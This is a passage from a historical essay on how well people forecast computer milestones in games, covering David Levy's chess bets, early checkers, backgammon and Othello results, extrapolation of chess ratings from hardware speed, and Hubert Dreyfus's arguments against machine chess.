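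The deciding match took place in Toronto in August and September 1978. Levy faced Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University that had dominated American computer tournaments for most of the decade. Levy had noticed that programs were good at short tactical sequences but could not plan beyond the depth of their search, and so chose quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. This approach nearly failed in the first game, which Levy was lucky to draw, but it won the next two. Levy lost the fourth game after trying a sharp, tactical opening, then returned to quiet moves and won the fifth game and the match, 3½–1½.

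A 70 percent score corresponds to a rating advantage of about 150 points, although five games are too few for a reliable estimate. Levy believed the real gap was at least 200 points. In a letter reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, he reported that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid promptly and that Kozdrowicki had not. McCarthy wrote that losing did not greatly disappoint him, because the bet had been on an intelligent program and all the real progress had come from brute force.

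Levy then made a second bet, of $1,000 over five years, with the computer scientist Dan McCracken. Levy won that too, by beating the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0 in 1984. He then stopped betting because programs were improving too fast. Instead, he and the magazine *Omni* offered $5,000 to the first team whose program could win a match.

Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy in all four games in London in December 1989. Levy had retired from tournaments in 1978 and was out of practice, but he considered Deep Thought stronger than he had ever been and had predicted the 4–0 score. McCarthy had forecast ten years and it took 21, a ratio of forecast to actual time of about 0.47. That is closer than Simon's 0.25, but McCarthy had chosen a much easier milestone.

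### What can be learned from a bet

McCarthy's remark at the party committed nobody to anything until Levy offered to bet a specific sum. The two men then had to agree on a deadline and a test, and the bet gave somebody a reason to arrange the match. Most forecasts of the period never led to agreed terms or a match.

The stakes are also some evidence of how confident the two sides were. Someone who accepts an even-money bet purely to make money must think the chance of winning is above 50 percent. Levy later claimed to have been "absolutely certain," but the bet alone does not show this. Offering £400 against £100 would have been better evidence, because that makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of winning above 80 percent. Michie's extra £250 shows that he was still willing to back a program with only about four years left.

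People also bet for reasons other than money. Levy enjoyed betting, and the publicity was good for business. Michie hoped to build the winning program. McCarthy's £250 was probably a much smaller sacrifice than Levy's £500. The wager may have affected the result, since Levy thought its fame encouraged people to write stronger programs.

Levy was right about the ten-year limit but badly wrong about the longer term. In about 1973, he speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes this beside the 1979 interview, in which Levy was "absolutely sure" that a computer would one day be world champion. Levy was himself an International Master, so Deep Thought's win against him in 1989 showed that a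 program had passed that standard 11 years before the century ended. His 1986 forecast that a program would beat the champion in 1997 was much more accurate.

Two smaller bets followed the same pattern. In 1974 Levy bet the programmers of Chaos, another chess program, $100 that they could not make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook perfectly within a year. They paid him without having started the work. In 1977 Levy made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, a programmer of the Soviet program Kaissa. About a year later Levy lost and owed him a case of Scotch.

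### The lone pessimist of 1980

In June 2012, Ken Thompson, best known for creating the Unix operating system, described a poll of participants at a world computer chess championship around 1980. They were asked whether and when a computer would beat the world champion, and as Thompson remembered it, everyone else was far too optimistic. He told the story at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, before the audience voted on a similar question about Go.

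Thompson, who had built Belle with Joe Condon, was well placed to judge. Belle won the 1980 championship, according to *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (Lipton, 2010). But Thompson's own date, 2011, was 14 years too late.

A post on Usenet, an early online discussion network, supports the date. In *John McCarthy and computer chess*, posted on November 25, 1981, mclure (1981) expected a computer world champion in 25 to 40 years and reported that "Thompson thinks 25-30," or between 2006 and 2011. The actual wait was 15½ years, so Thompson's ratio of forecast to actual wait was between 1.6 and 1.9. His proportional error was much smaller than Simon's and in the opposite direction.

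The post also explains that Thompson suspected brute force had hit a "brick wall" because programs searching seven or eight plies in the middle of a game were barely playing at master level. But programs kept improving. Belle earned an official master rating in 1983, and Müller and Schaeffer put the strength of programs in the second half of the 1980s at 2500. By May 1990 Thompson's view had changed, and in the foreword to a book on computer chess, Thompson (1990) described the game as "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology."

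The post does not mention the poll, so the evidence that the others were more optimistic is Thompson's memory some three decades later. Without the others' dates, nobody can tell whether Thompson's forecast was better than theirs. Any answer from 1984 to 2010 was closer to 1997 than Thompson's. Measured by the ratio of predicted to actual wait, an optimist would have needed to say about 1990 or later to beat Thompson. A participant who predicted a wait of 15 years in 1980 would have seemed optimistic to Thompson but missed by only two years.

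## Early wins that were read as mastery

In 1957, Simon and Newell could cite no computer victories over strong chess players. In checkers, backgammon and Othello, programs did beat well-known players early on, and many people concluded that the programs had caught up with the best humans. That conclusion was premature by more than a decade in checkers and backgammon, and probably in Othello too.

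### Samuel's one win at checkers

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, wrote a checkers program that learned from the games it played. In 1961 the editors of a book on AI asked him for an appendix on the program's best game, so he looked for a strong opponent. He chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, and the program beat him in 1962.

IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players." But Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints part of a book by Jonathan Schaeffer. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, say Nealey never ranked higher than the class below master. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now describes Nealey as a "self-described" master.

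Schaeffer later checked the game with Chinook. It was level until Nealey's 16th move, which took the last guard off his back row and let his computer opponent promote a piece to a king. An 11-ply search was enough for Chinook to find that the move lost by force. The opponent later made a mistake that should have allowed a draw, but Nealey missed it. Both the result and his later praise for "a perfect ending without one misstep" were therefore misleading.

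The program won none of its next 14 games against strong players. In a six-game rematch by mail, Nealey won one game and drew five. Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing each other for the world championship, then won all eight of their games against it, in 1965 or 1966 (accounts differ). Samuel acknowledged in his 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters."

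Fewer people heard about the losses. Magazine articles in 1978 and 1979 called computers unbeatable at checkers. Trissel (1985) asked an online chess group *Why can't a machine be World's Checkers Champ?*, and one reply claimed that Samuel's program had been better than every human player.

The mathematician Richard Bellman predicted in 1965 that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years, meaning that a computer could work out perfect play. Schaeffer and Lake present this forecast as a result of the Nealey game, which is doubtful because Bellman (1965) based it on dynamic programming, a method of solving a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones. He did, however, call Samuel's program the most successful of its kind. The University of Alberta announced in April 2007 that Schaeffer's team had solved the game from its starting position. This took 42 years instead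 of ten, so the ratio of predicted to actual time was 0.24, almost the same as for Simon's chess forecast.

The Nealey game may also have cost checkers researchers money. In 1991 Schaeffer applied to Canada's main science funding agency for a grant to study AI through checkers, and the agency refused. The following year he asked an official why, and the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is Schaeffer's own recollection of one conversation, but it is the only direct evidence that any of these games affected funding. Schaeffer and Lake also blame the Nealey game for researchers' move from checkers to chess. Tom Truscott, who had co-written a checkers program at Duke University, gave a different reason. He thought few people worked on checkers programs because checkers was not considered an intellectual game.

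### The Duke program and Tinsley

Truscott, Eric Jensen and Bruce Wright knew only the rules of checkers when they wrote their program. On May 7, 1977, it played two games at once against Samuel's, with the operators passing moves by telephone. Time ran out before the games were finished. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) reported that Duke seemed to be winning both games, though one might still have been a draw, and suggested a rematch. By 1985 Truscott remembered that the Duke program had "easily" beaten Samuel's.

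The program also played five friendly games that May against Elbert Lowder, a grandmaster whom Truscott considered about second in the world. It won one, drew two and lost two. In January 1980 Martin Gardner reported in *Scientific American* that Jensen and Truscott ranked it about tenth in the world. Their colleague Bierman thought it was "knocking at the door" of the world championship.

Two points out of five against Lowder was a respectable score, but a much weaker program could have managed it. A program rated about 190 Elo points below Lowder, with a 10 percent chance of winning each game and a 30 percent chance of drawing, would score at least two points about 24 percent of the time.

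Checkers players were scornful. W. B. Grandjean wrote in a checkers bulletin in August 1977 that several thousand average club players could easily beat either the Duke or the Stanford program. That was probably too harsh, because a program that weak would have been very unlikely to take two points from Lowder. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, conceded that such programs might consider a lot of positions but added, "They do not see much!"

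The Duke team accepted a $5,000 challenge to play Tinsley but later decided against the match, which could have settled the argument over the program's strength. Even tenth place would have left the program far from the title. Truscott himself described the gap in 1979 between Tinsley and everyone else as "just incredible."

### Backgammon in Monte Carlo

The backgammon program BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa on July 15, 1979, the day after he won the world title. The program ran on a computer at Carnegie Mellon University, linked by satellite to a robot in Monte Carlo. Each side put up $2,500, and the first to reach seven points would win the $5,000.

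The score of 7–1 sounds more one-sided than the match was. The program won four of only five games. Backgammon players can offer to double the stakes during a game, so some games counted for more than one point.

Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, had given it a 35 to 40 percent chance of winning. Bookmakers offered 3 to 2 against the machine and 2 to 1 on for Villa, which implies a 37.5 percent chance for the machine after removing their margin. Hans Berliner, who wrote BKG 9.8, thought Magriel's estimate was too high. But Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, estimated that a good intermediate player would win about one in three matches of this length against a world-class opponent.

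The win was therefore very weak evidence that BKG 9.8 was as good as Villa. A player of Villa's strength would win half of such matches, only one and a half times as often as a good intermediate. Someone who beforehand gave the program a 10 percent chance of being Villa's equal and a 90 percent chance of being a good intermediate should have raised the 10 percent to only about 14 percent after the match.

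Berliner studied the moves and reported in *Computer Backgammon* (1980) that the program failed to make the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, though only one of these errors gave it any trouble. Villa made the technically correct play almost every time, so Berliner concluded that Villa had played better. He rated the program only an advanced intermediate.

The program had also been lucky. It was losing the third game until Villa's bad rolls left a piece exposed. In the fifth, it fell behind in the race to bring its pieces home, then outrolled Villa by 31 points of movement over the next 12 turns. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 points, so the difference between two sets of 12 rolls has a standard deviation of about 21. A player would be that lucky about 7 percent of the time. Even so, BKG 9.8 had only about a 20 percent chance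 of winning the game before it rolled a double six on its last turn.

In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) conceded that the program had rolled better but argued that such a score against a world champion could not be due entirely to luck. That is true in the sense that a beginner would have had little chance, but it does not show that the program was anywhere near Villa's level.

The program's reputation also grew as people retold its results. Berliner gave it all 80 of Villa's unforced decisions, and it chose Villa's move in 51. Of the other 29, Berliner judged the program's choice clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and left the remaining 21 for stronger players to judge. In the 1985 online discussion, a contributor who had read about this test remembered the program agreeing with Villa "in almost all cases."

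There seems to be no record of the win affecting research funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was already paying for Berliner's work. Berliner expected the program to become hard for the best players to beat with more knowledge and better tuning. A different program, TD-Gammon, reached that level in the 1990s after training on about 1.5 million games against itself.

### How far luck can carry a weaker player

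A simplified example shows how little a five-game match can prove. Suppose a player has a 45 percent chance of winning each game, every game counts the same and there are no draws. The chance of winning at least four games out of five is

5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ = 0.113 + 0.018 = 0.131

or about 13 percent, against 19 percent for an equal player. A 4–1 result is therefore only slightly more likely for the equal player than for the weaker one.

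Longer matches separate the two, but slowly:

| Games played | Chance that the 45 percent player wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 401 | 2% |

The table assumes that someone fixed the number of games in advance and that the result became known whoever won. Early man-machine games rarely met those conditions. Samuel was looking for a game good enough to print, and a program's win was more newsworthy than a loss. A program with a 20 percent chance of winning each game has a 67 percent chance of beating at least one of five strong opponents if it plays each of them once.

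### Othello

On June 19, 1981, The Moor, a program from David Levy's company, won a tournament game against Hiroshi Inoue, the reigning world Othello champion. Levy was fairly careful about what this meant, writing in 1984 that programs beat the strongest players "from time to time". Truscott went further in 1985, mentioning in passing that computers dominated the game.

Iago, the leading Othello program of the early 1980s, had an even weaker claim to mastery. It regularly beat other programs but lost both of its games against world-class humans. Its reputation for world championship caliber play came from a different test, in which it predicted 59 percent of the moves human experts had played.

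Agreement with experts is a poor measure of strength because many positions have an obvious move, and a few bad mistakes can lose a game. BKG 9.8 agreed with Villa 64 percent of the time, but Berliner rated it only an advanced intermediate. The two percentages come from different games, so they are not directly comparable, and neither shows how serious the disagreements were.

By the end of the decade, Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan had written a much stronger program, Bill. It won all its test games against Iago and its only game against Brian Rose, the highest-rated American player. Lee and Mahajan concluded that Bill was one of the best Othello players in the world, and perhaps the best. But the wins against Iago showed only that Bill was better than a program that had never beaten a top human, and the only evidence of its strength against humans was the game with Rose.

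A comparison by Michael Buro cast doubt on that claim. Before the 1997 match with Murakami, he compared Bill with a three-ply Logistello in five-minute games. Bill only held its own, and Buro considered the three-ply version "mediocre" by the human standards of 1997.

Buro suggested that either human players had improved considerably in the meantime or researchers had overestimated the early programs by using unreliable methods. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because it compared Bill with the players of 1997. Bill may have been closer to the top when Lee and Mahajan made their claim, but one win over Rose was not enough to establish that claim. There is no sign that the claims for Iago or Bill changed anyone's funding.

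### Scrabble, where the strength went unnoticed

By contrast, outsiders underestimated the Scrabble program Maven. Brian Sheppard started developing it in 1986, and that December it won eight games and lost two in a tournament with an elite field, finishing second on a tiebreak. Sheppard did not enter it in the Computer Olympiads, the main competitions between programs, so outsiders had little to compare it with. Peterson (1997) quoted Matthew Ginsberg, who had organized an exhibition of seven game-playing programs, as saying that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level in any of those games, which included Scrabble.

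At that exhibition Maven lost both its games to Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America, but two games were too few to show which was stronger. In 1998, after its 6–3 win over the champion and runner-up, Maven beat Logan 9–5.

These scores would not have been conclusive on their own either, since an equal player would win at least nine of 14 games about 21 percent of the time. Analysis of the moves in those games provided clearer evidence, finding that Maven lost an average of nine points a game through mistakes and Logan lost 40. Sheppard invited anyone who doubted Maven's superiority to play it, and nobody accepted.

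A forecaster would probably date superhuman Scrabble to 1998, because the matches took place that year. Maven may have reached that level years earlier, but it had played too few serious games against top players for anyone to know.

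## Extrapolating chess ratings from hardware speed

Chess programs left a much better record of their progress than Maven did. By the early 1980s they had been playing rated humans for about 15 years. Programmers could also make a program search deeper and measure how much stronger it became. Several people extrapolated from these measurements to predict when a program would reach the world champion's level, and some of their dates fell within a few years of 1997.

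### Thompson's experiment with Belle

Ken Thompson published the best-known measurement in 1982. He had Belle play copies of itself that differed only in search depth, in five 20-game matches ranging from three plies against four to seven against eight.

Three-ply Belle scored 4 points out of 20 against four-ply Belle. Under the Elo formula, this is a gap of 400 × log₁₀(16/4), or 241 rating points. Four-ply Belle scored 5½ out of 20 against five-ply Belle, a gap of 168. The gap averaged 246 points per ply over the five matches, but Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the result as a steady gain of about 200.

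Twenty games give only a rough estimate. The rating gap would have been 147 if three-ply Belle had scored two more points, and 382 if it had scored two fewer.

Thompson and Joe Condon then played every depth from four to nine plies against every other, 300 games in all. Each extra ply added an average of 217 points, but the gains shrank beyond about seven plies. That fits Thompson's 1981 suspicion that brute force had hit a "brick wall," although 20-game matches were too short to establish that the decline was real.

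Self-play may also overstate how much deeper search raises a program's rating against people. Two copies of Belle had the same flaws in their chess knowledge, so the deeper copy won by searching further ahead. A human grandmaster could exploit flaws that extra depth did not fix.

### From search depth to a date

An extra ply multiplies the work by some factor b, which is about six with good pruning. A machine that runs S/S₀ times faster can therefore search log(S/S₀)/log b plies deeper in the same time. If each ply adds g points, the new rating is

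R = R₀ + g × log(S/S₀) / log b

where R₀ is the rating at the old speed S₀. With g = 200 and b = 6, each doubling of speed adds 77 points. Going from one million positions a second to two million helps as much as going from 100 million to 200 million. If speed doubles at regular intervals, the rating therefore climbs in a straight line, by 52 points a year for a doubling every 18 months or 39 for a doubling every two years.

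*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that Belle passed a rating of 2200 in 1983. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2800, so a program needed another 600 points to match him. At 200 points per ply, it had to search three plies deeper. Each ply takes six times the speed, so three take 6³, or 216, times the speed, which is 7.75 doublings. If speed doubles every 18 months, this takes 11.6 years, and a program reaches Kasparov's level in about 1995. Doubling every two years stretches this to 15.5 years and moves the date to 1998 or 1999.

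Small changes to the inputs change the answer a lot. The target in the example is wrong because Belle's 2200 was an American rating, and American ratings ran higher than international ones, by about 150 points in David Levy's estimate for 1978. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's record at about 2900 on the scale they used for their own machine. The gain per doubling is also uncertain. Robinson (1995), extrapolating from Thompson's results, estimated a gain of only 40 points per doubling above 2500.

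The table counts from the middle of 1983 and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points a ply, six times the work, target 2800 | 1995 | 1999 |
| 250 points a ply | 1992 | 1995 |
| 150 points a ply | 1999 | 2004 |
| Four times the work per ply | 1992 | 1995 |
| Target 2900 | 1997 | 2001 |
| 40 points per doubling above 2500 | 2000 | 2006 |

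A careful forecaster in 1983 could have defended any date from 1992 to 2006, but opinion at the time ranged far more widely, from a few years to never.

### The published forecasts

Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, plotted programs' performance ratings in events with strong human players against the year and drew the best-fitting straight line. A performance rating is the rating that would match a program's score in a given event. This method was simpler and needed no assumption about hardware.

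Two accounts give different years for when the line reached a match win over the world champion. In the 2005 interview for the Computer History Museum, Levy said it was 1997 and called this "spot on." But *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a Usenet discussion from before the match, gives 1994. In it, Jay Whitley summarized Levy and Monty Newborn's 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess* and described a graph of ratings from 1967 to 1985.

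The earlier account, which gives 1994, deserves more weight. Whitley was reporting on a recent book by Levy, four years before anyone knew the outcome, while Levy was recalling a 19-year-old article whose subject had since become famous. The two dates could both be correct if the line reached the champion's rating in 1994 and Levy allowed three more years for a match win, but neither account mentions this. A forecast of 1994 would still have been a good one.

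Levy does not seem to have believed it for long. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would beat the human world champion. Levy said 2014. The mean, excluding those who said never, was 2005, and Whitley thought the median was about 2000. In 2005 Levy admitted that he had not expected Deep Blue to win in 1997, because he had spent so many years hearing predictions that proved too optimistic.

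In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues, the designers of Deep Thought, reported that their machine examined 750,000 positions a second and had been performing above 2600. Its successor was to examine more than a billion, which they expected to add about 800 points and bring its rating to 3400, some 500 above Kasparov's record. This closely matches the formula, since a 1,333-fold increase in speed allows about four more plies if each ply takes six times the work. They thought speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would win "perhaps as soon as 1992."

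Hans Berliner and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in the same year from their own self-play experiments with Hitech. In the abstract that Regan quotes, they argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess." This claim is hard to score because Deep Blue had both deeper search and more chess knowledge, but it was a misleading guide to when the milestone would arrive.

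Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, moved even further from the trend. He had answered 2000 in the Edmonton survey, but in March 1993 he revised this to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years working on the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not. He was right about this weakness but wrong to suppose that a program had to solve such problems before it could beat Kasparov.

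Richard Title, another contributor to the discussion, made better use of the formula. Somebody had suggested that a commercial program on a 100 MHz Pentium might beat the champion. Title calculated that the new chip was about four times as fast as the old one, which was worth less than a ply and would raise a 2400 program to 2600 at best. He thought a program running on 1,000 processors would gain much more.

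Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, forecast in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, according to AGIRecord's *kurzweil-1990*. This happened a year before his deadline, but the sentence quoted there contains no calculation, so it is weak evidence for any particular forecasting method.

In *ROBOT* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec published a chart on which computers' chess ratings rise steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. The chart is not a forecast, because it appeared after Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, could not find the sources for the chart's numbers.

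### Smaller gains, faster chips

The formula assumes that every ply is worth the same, which researchers debated for two decades. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that in several experiments a program searching one ply deeper kept scoring about 80 percent, equivalent to about 240 rating points, but they concluded that the returns do diminish. The samples had usually been too small to settle the question. Ernst Heinz then ran 17,150 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, and found diminishing returns with 95 percent confidence.

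The value of a ply also depends on the program. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a later forum exchange, jack512 and bob put it at about 50 points for modern programs. These programs search so selectively that an extra ply often takes less than twice the time, so doubling hardware speed can gain more than 50 points. But a forecast that combined Thompson's 200 points per ply with the shorter time a modern program needs for each ply would have greatly overestimated the gain from faster hardware.

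Deep Blue's results directly test the formula. In 1997 it examined 200 million positions a second, about 267 times as many as Deep Thought in 1990. That should have added 620 points and raised its rating to about 3220. Against an opponent rated 2900, it should have scored 5.2 points out of 6, but it scored 3½. The 1996 version, which ran at half the speed, should have scored 4.8 but scored 2. Over the two matches, Deep Blue scored 5½ points where the formula predicted 10, a shortfall too large to explain by luck.

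The Deep Blue team had lowered its own estimate by the time it planned the hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes a figure of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Even this was too high. If Deep Blue was roughly level with Kasparov in 1997, it had gained about 300 points over Deep Thought from eight doublings in speed, or fewer than 40 per doubling, which is close to the figure Robinson used.

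The machines nevertheless arrived roughly on time because their speed grew much faster than that of ordinary computers. Feng-hsiung Hsu had put a move generator on a single chip, which could process ten times as many moves a second as Hitech's array of 64 chips. IBM later paid for hundreds of improved chips. Deep Thought reached 750,000 positions a second in August 1988, and the machines' speed doubled about every 13 months from then until May 1997.

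Both assumptions in the usual calculation were wrong, in opposite directions. Hardware speed doubled almost twice as often as the assumed once every two years, and each doubling added about half as many rating points as assumed. The top rating rose by about 34 points a year, compared with the 39 that the formula predicts.

Ken Thompson's forecast went wrong on only one of the assumptions. He recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations in the early 1980s had put world-class play at 12 or 13 plies, four or five more than Belle searched. This was an excellent estimate, since Regan gives 13 plies for Deep Blue. But in 1981 Thompson expected the milestone to take 25 to 30 years, which was 9 to 14 years too long. At six times the work per ply, his date implies that speed would double only every two to three years. If he worked it out this way, he was late because he did not foresee the chips.

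### The part played by chess knowledge

Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata attributed most of Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches against Kasparov to added knowledge. The ratings offer some support for this. Deep Blue's score in 1996 corresponds to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's, and its score in 1997 to a rating 58 points above his, a gain of nearly 180 points. The doubling of its speed accounts for 77 of those points, or fewer than 40 based on what the machines actually gained per doubling.

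However, if half the games are draws, a rating gap estimated from six games has a standard error of about 100 points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 140 points, so the whole swing between the matches could be due to chance. Grandmasters' comments on how differently the machine played are better evidence for Simon and Munakata's view than the scores are.

Their argument is also a stronger objection to the speed formula than to Levy's line, because the formula includes only the gains from faster search. Levy's line is drawn through past results, so it reflects everything programmers did to improve their programs, and it stays accurate as long as they keep finding improvements at the same rate.

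The two causes are hard to separate. The 2022 study by Thompson, Ge and Manso, which covers programs from 1957 to 2019, finds a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. That is 73 points per doubling, close to the 77 in the worked example. Computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and Thompson, Ge and Manso attribute only the remaining 12 percent to better algorithms and everything else.

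That split is not convincing. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so comparing ratings with computing power attributes software gains to hardware. The study cites a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz personal computer from 1994. Regan describes an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone trounced a program from ten years earlier running on hardware 50 times as fast. At 77 points per doubling, the older program's faster hardware should have been worth more than 430 points.

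### Luck and selective memory

The forecasts look less impressive side by side than individually. The last column shows the predicted wait divided by the actual wait, both in calendar years, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's trend line | 1986 | 1994 (or 1997, as he recalled) | 0.7 (or 1.0) |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 1994 | 0.6 |
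| Mean of the Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2005 | 2.0 |
| David Levy, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2014 | 3.1 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | By 1998 | 1.1 |
| Hsu and colleagues, earliest date | 1990 | 1992 | 0.3 |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 4.3–6.8 |

Levy made two of these forecasts, and the one he chose to recall later was the accurate one. With enough people guessing, someone was also bound to be close. The 1993 discussion alone produced dates of 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008 and 2020 for a match win. One contributor, Steven Edwards, had bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach an American rating of 2400 before the end of 1990, and had won with about a year to spare. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion strength by the end of 1995, which was too early by less than a year and a half.

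The exact year was also partly luck. Kasparov lost the match by a single point, after resigning the second game in a position he could have drawn. Levy said in 2005 that Kasparov had still been slightly stronger, although *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) had placed Deep Blue among the world's top four. If Kasparov had avoided defeat and IBM had still retired the machine, the next chance might have come several years later, and people would now praise the forecasts of 2000 or 2002 instead.

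Luck is only part of the explanation. Forecasters who extrapolated the trend were wrong by three to five years, while those who relied on their own judgment instead, as Levy and Hyatt did, were wrong by 13 years or more. This comparison rests on few cases, and the forecasters knew one another's work. But solid data supported the trend, and the reasons for expecting it to stop were mostly observations about what programs could not yet do.

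### Ratings since 1997

The straight line in ratings before 1997 continued afterward, which suggests it was not an accident. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) describes the ratings of the best programs as "strikingly linear", rising from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, or about 37 points a year. The 2022 study gives nearly the same rate, 37.6 points a year, for 1957 to 2019.

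The Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings offer a more careful test, because the association plays programs against one another on standard hardware over thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the top rating on the association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It looked for discontinuities, which are jumps above the earlier trend, and measured their size in years of progress at the previous rate. It found none of ten years or more, and the largest jump, in 2008, was four years.

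Even that jump was partly an artifact of a hardware change. The association moved some programs to much faster computers at about the time when a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took over the top of the list. A 2013 report by Katja Grace, quoted by AI Impacts, concluded that the new program and the new hardware had each produced a large jump. Two other rating lists also showed large jumps at about that time without changing their hardware, so Deep Rybka 3 really was much stronger. But the Swedish jump was roughly 120 points bigger than theirs, and the average program on the Swedish list gained about the same amount that year.

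A similar jump came in 2020, when the free program Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain over the previous version at roughly 130 points, or three and a half years of progress at the long-run rate. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) also treats it as a notable discontinuity. On that paper's scale, doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 points to Stockfish's rating, so the network raised the rating about as much as a computer two and a half times faster would have.

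These later ratings come from programs playing each other, and the lists do not agree well. Regan, writing in about 2017, found no program above 3230 on one competition's list, while the 2022 study gives Stockfish 3547 in July 2021, so it is hard to tell whether progress has slowed. Regan thinks it has, and argues that it must eventually because ratings have an upper limit. If today's best program drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 95 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points. No increase in speed could then raise a program's rating beyond that lead.

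## Arguments that strong play needs human intuition

Levy and Hyatt were years out, but both of them named dates. Other skeptics argued from principle that a program could not play as well as a human expert, whatever the year. Such a forecast seems correct every year until a program succeeds, and it includes no predicted wait to compare with the actual one. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Experts see good moves without calculating.
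2. Nobody can write this skill down as rules.
3. Programs can only follow rules.
4. Programs therefore cannot play as well as experts.

The best-known version of this argument came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling quicksilver had convinced them that they could make gold.

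### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus started from a transcript, quoted by Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out." Simon thought heuristics guided the whole process. Dreyfus asked why players who could search quickly and accurately without being aware of it would switch to slow, conscious calculation halfway through. He concluded that the player had drawn on a vague awareness of the whole board, much as somebody looking for a friend in a crowd is vaguely aware of the other faces.

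Dreyfus argued that a digital computer could not handle some ideas the way human chess players do, and he used danger as an example. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what a capture would uncover, who is ahead and whether either side can force checkmate. Some of these depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. A programmer who defines danger simply gets crude play, and one who tries to define it fully ends up with a circular definition. Human players make the idea only as precise as each decision requires. Dreyfus believed that a digital computer could not do this, because it handles only definite, unambiguous items.

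A program does not need a definition of danger to detect that a rook is in danger. If it looks several moves ahead, it can find the threatening capture just by counting pieces. Its evaluation can be crude if its search is deep enough.

### What Dreyfus ruled out

Later writers often made Dreyfus's claim stronger than it was. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, has him asserting that no program could defeat a ten-year-old. In fact he reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in October 1960. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he said that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. The 1965 paper contains several different claims, which fared differently:

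| Claim in 1965 | Kind of claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No chess program "can play even amateur chess" | Description of existing programs | Out of date by 1967, when Mac Hack was playing in tournaments |
| A machine could in principle calculate chess to the end | Concession | Nobody has done this, and programs did not need it to beat the champion |
| Refining a heuristic program's evaluation will meet a limit "of principle" | Argument about a method | Programs became superhuman without a complete definition of ideas such as danger |
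| Significant progress in games such as chess and Go must await a different sort of computer | Forecast | Digital computers beat the best players at both |

Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack in 1967, in a game arranged by Seymour Papert, who later bet against Levy. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves beside Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus replied that he had stated a fact about 1965, not made a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

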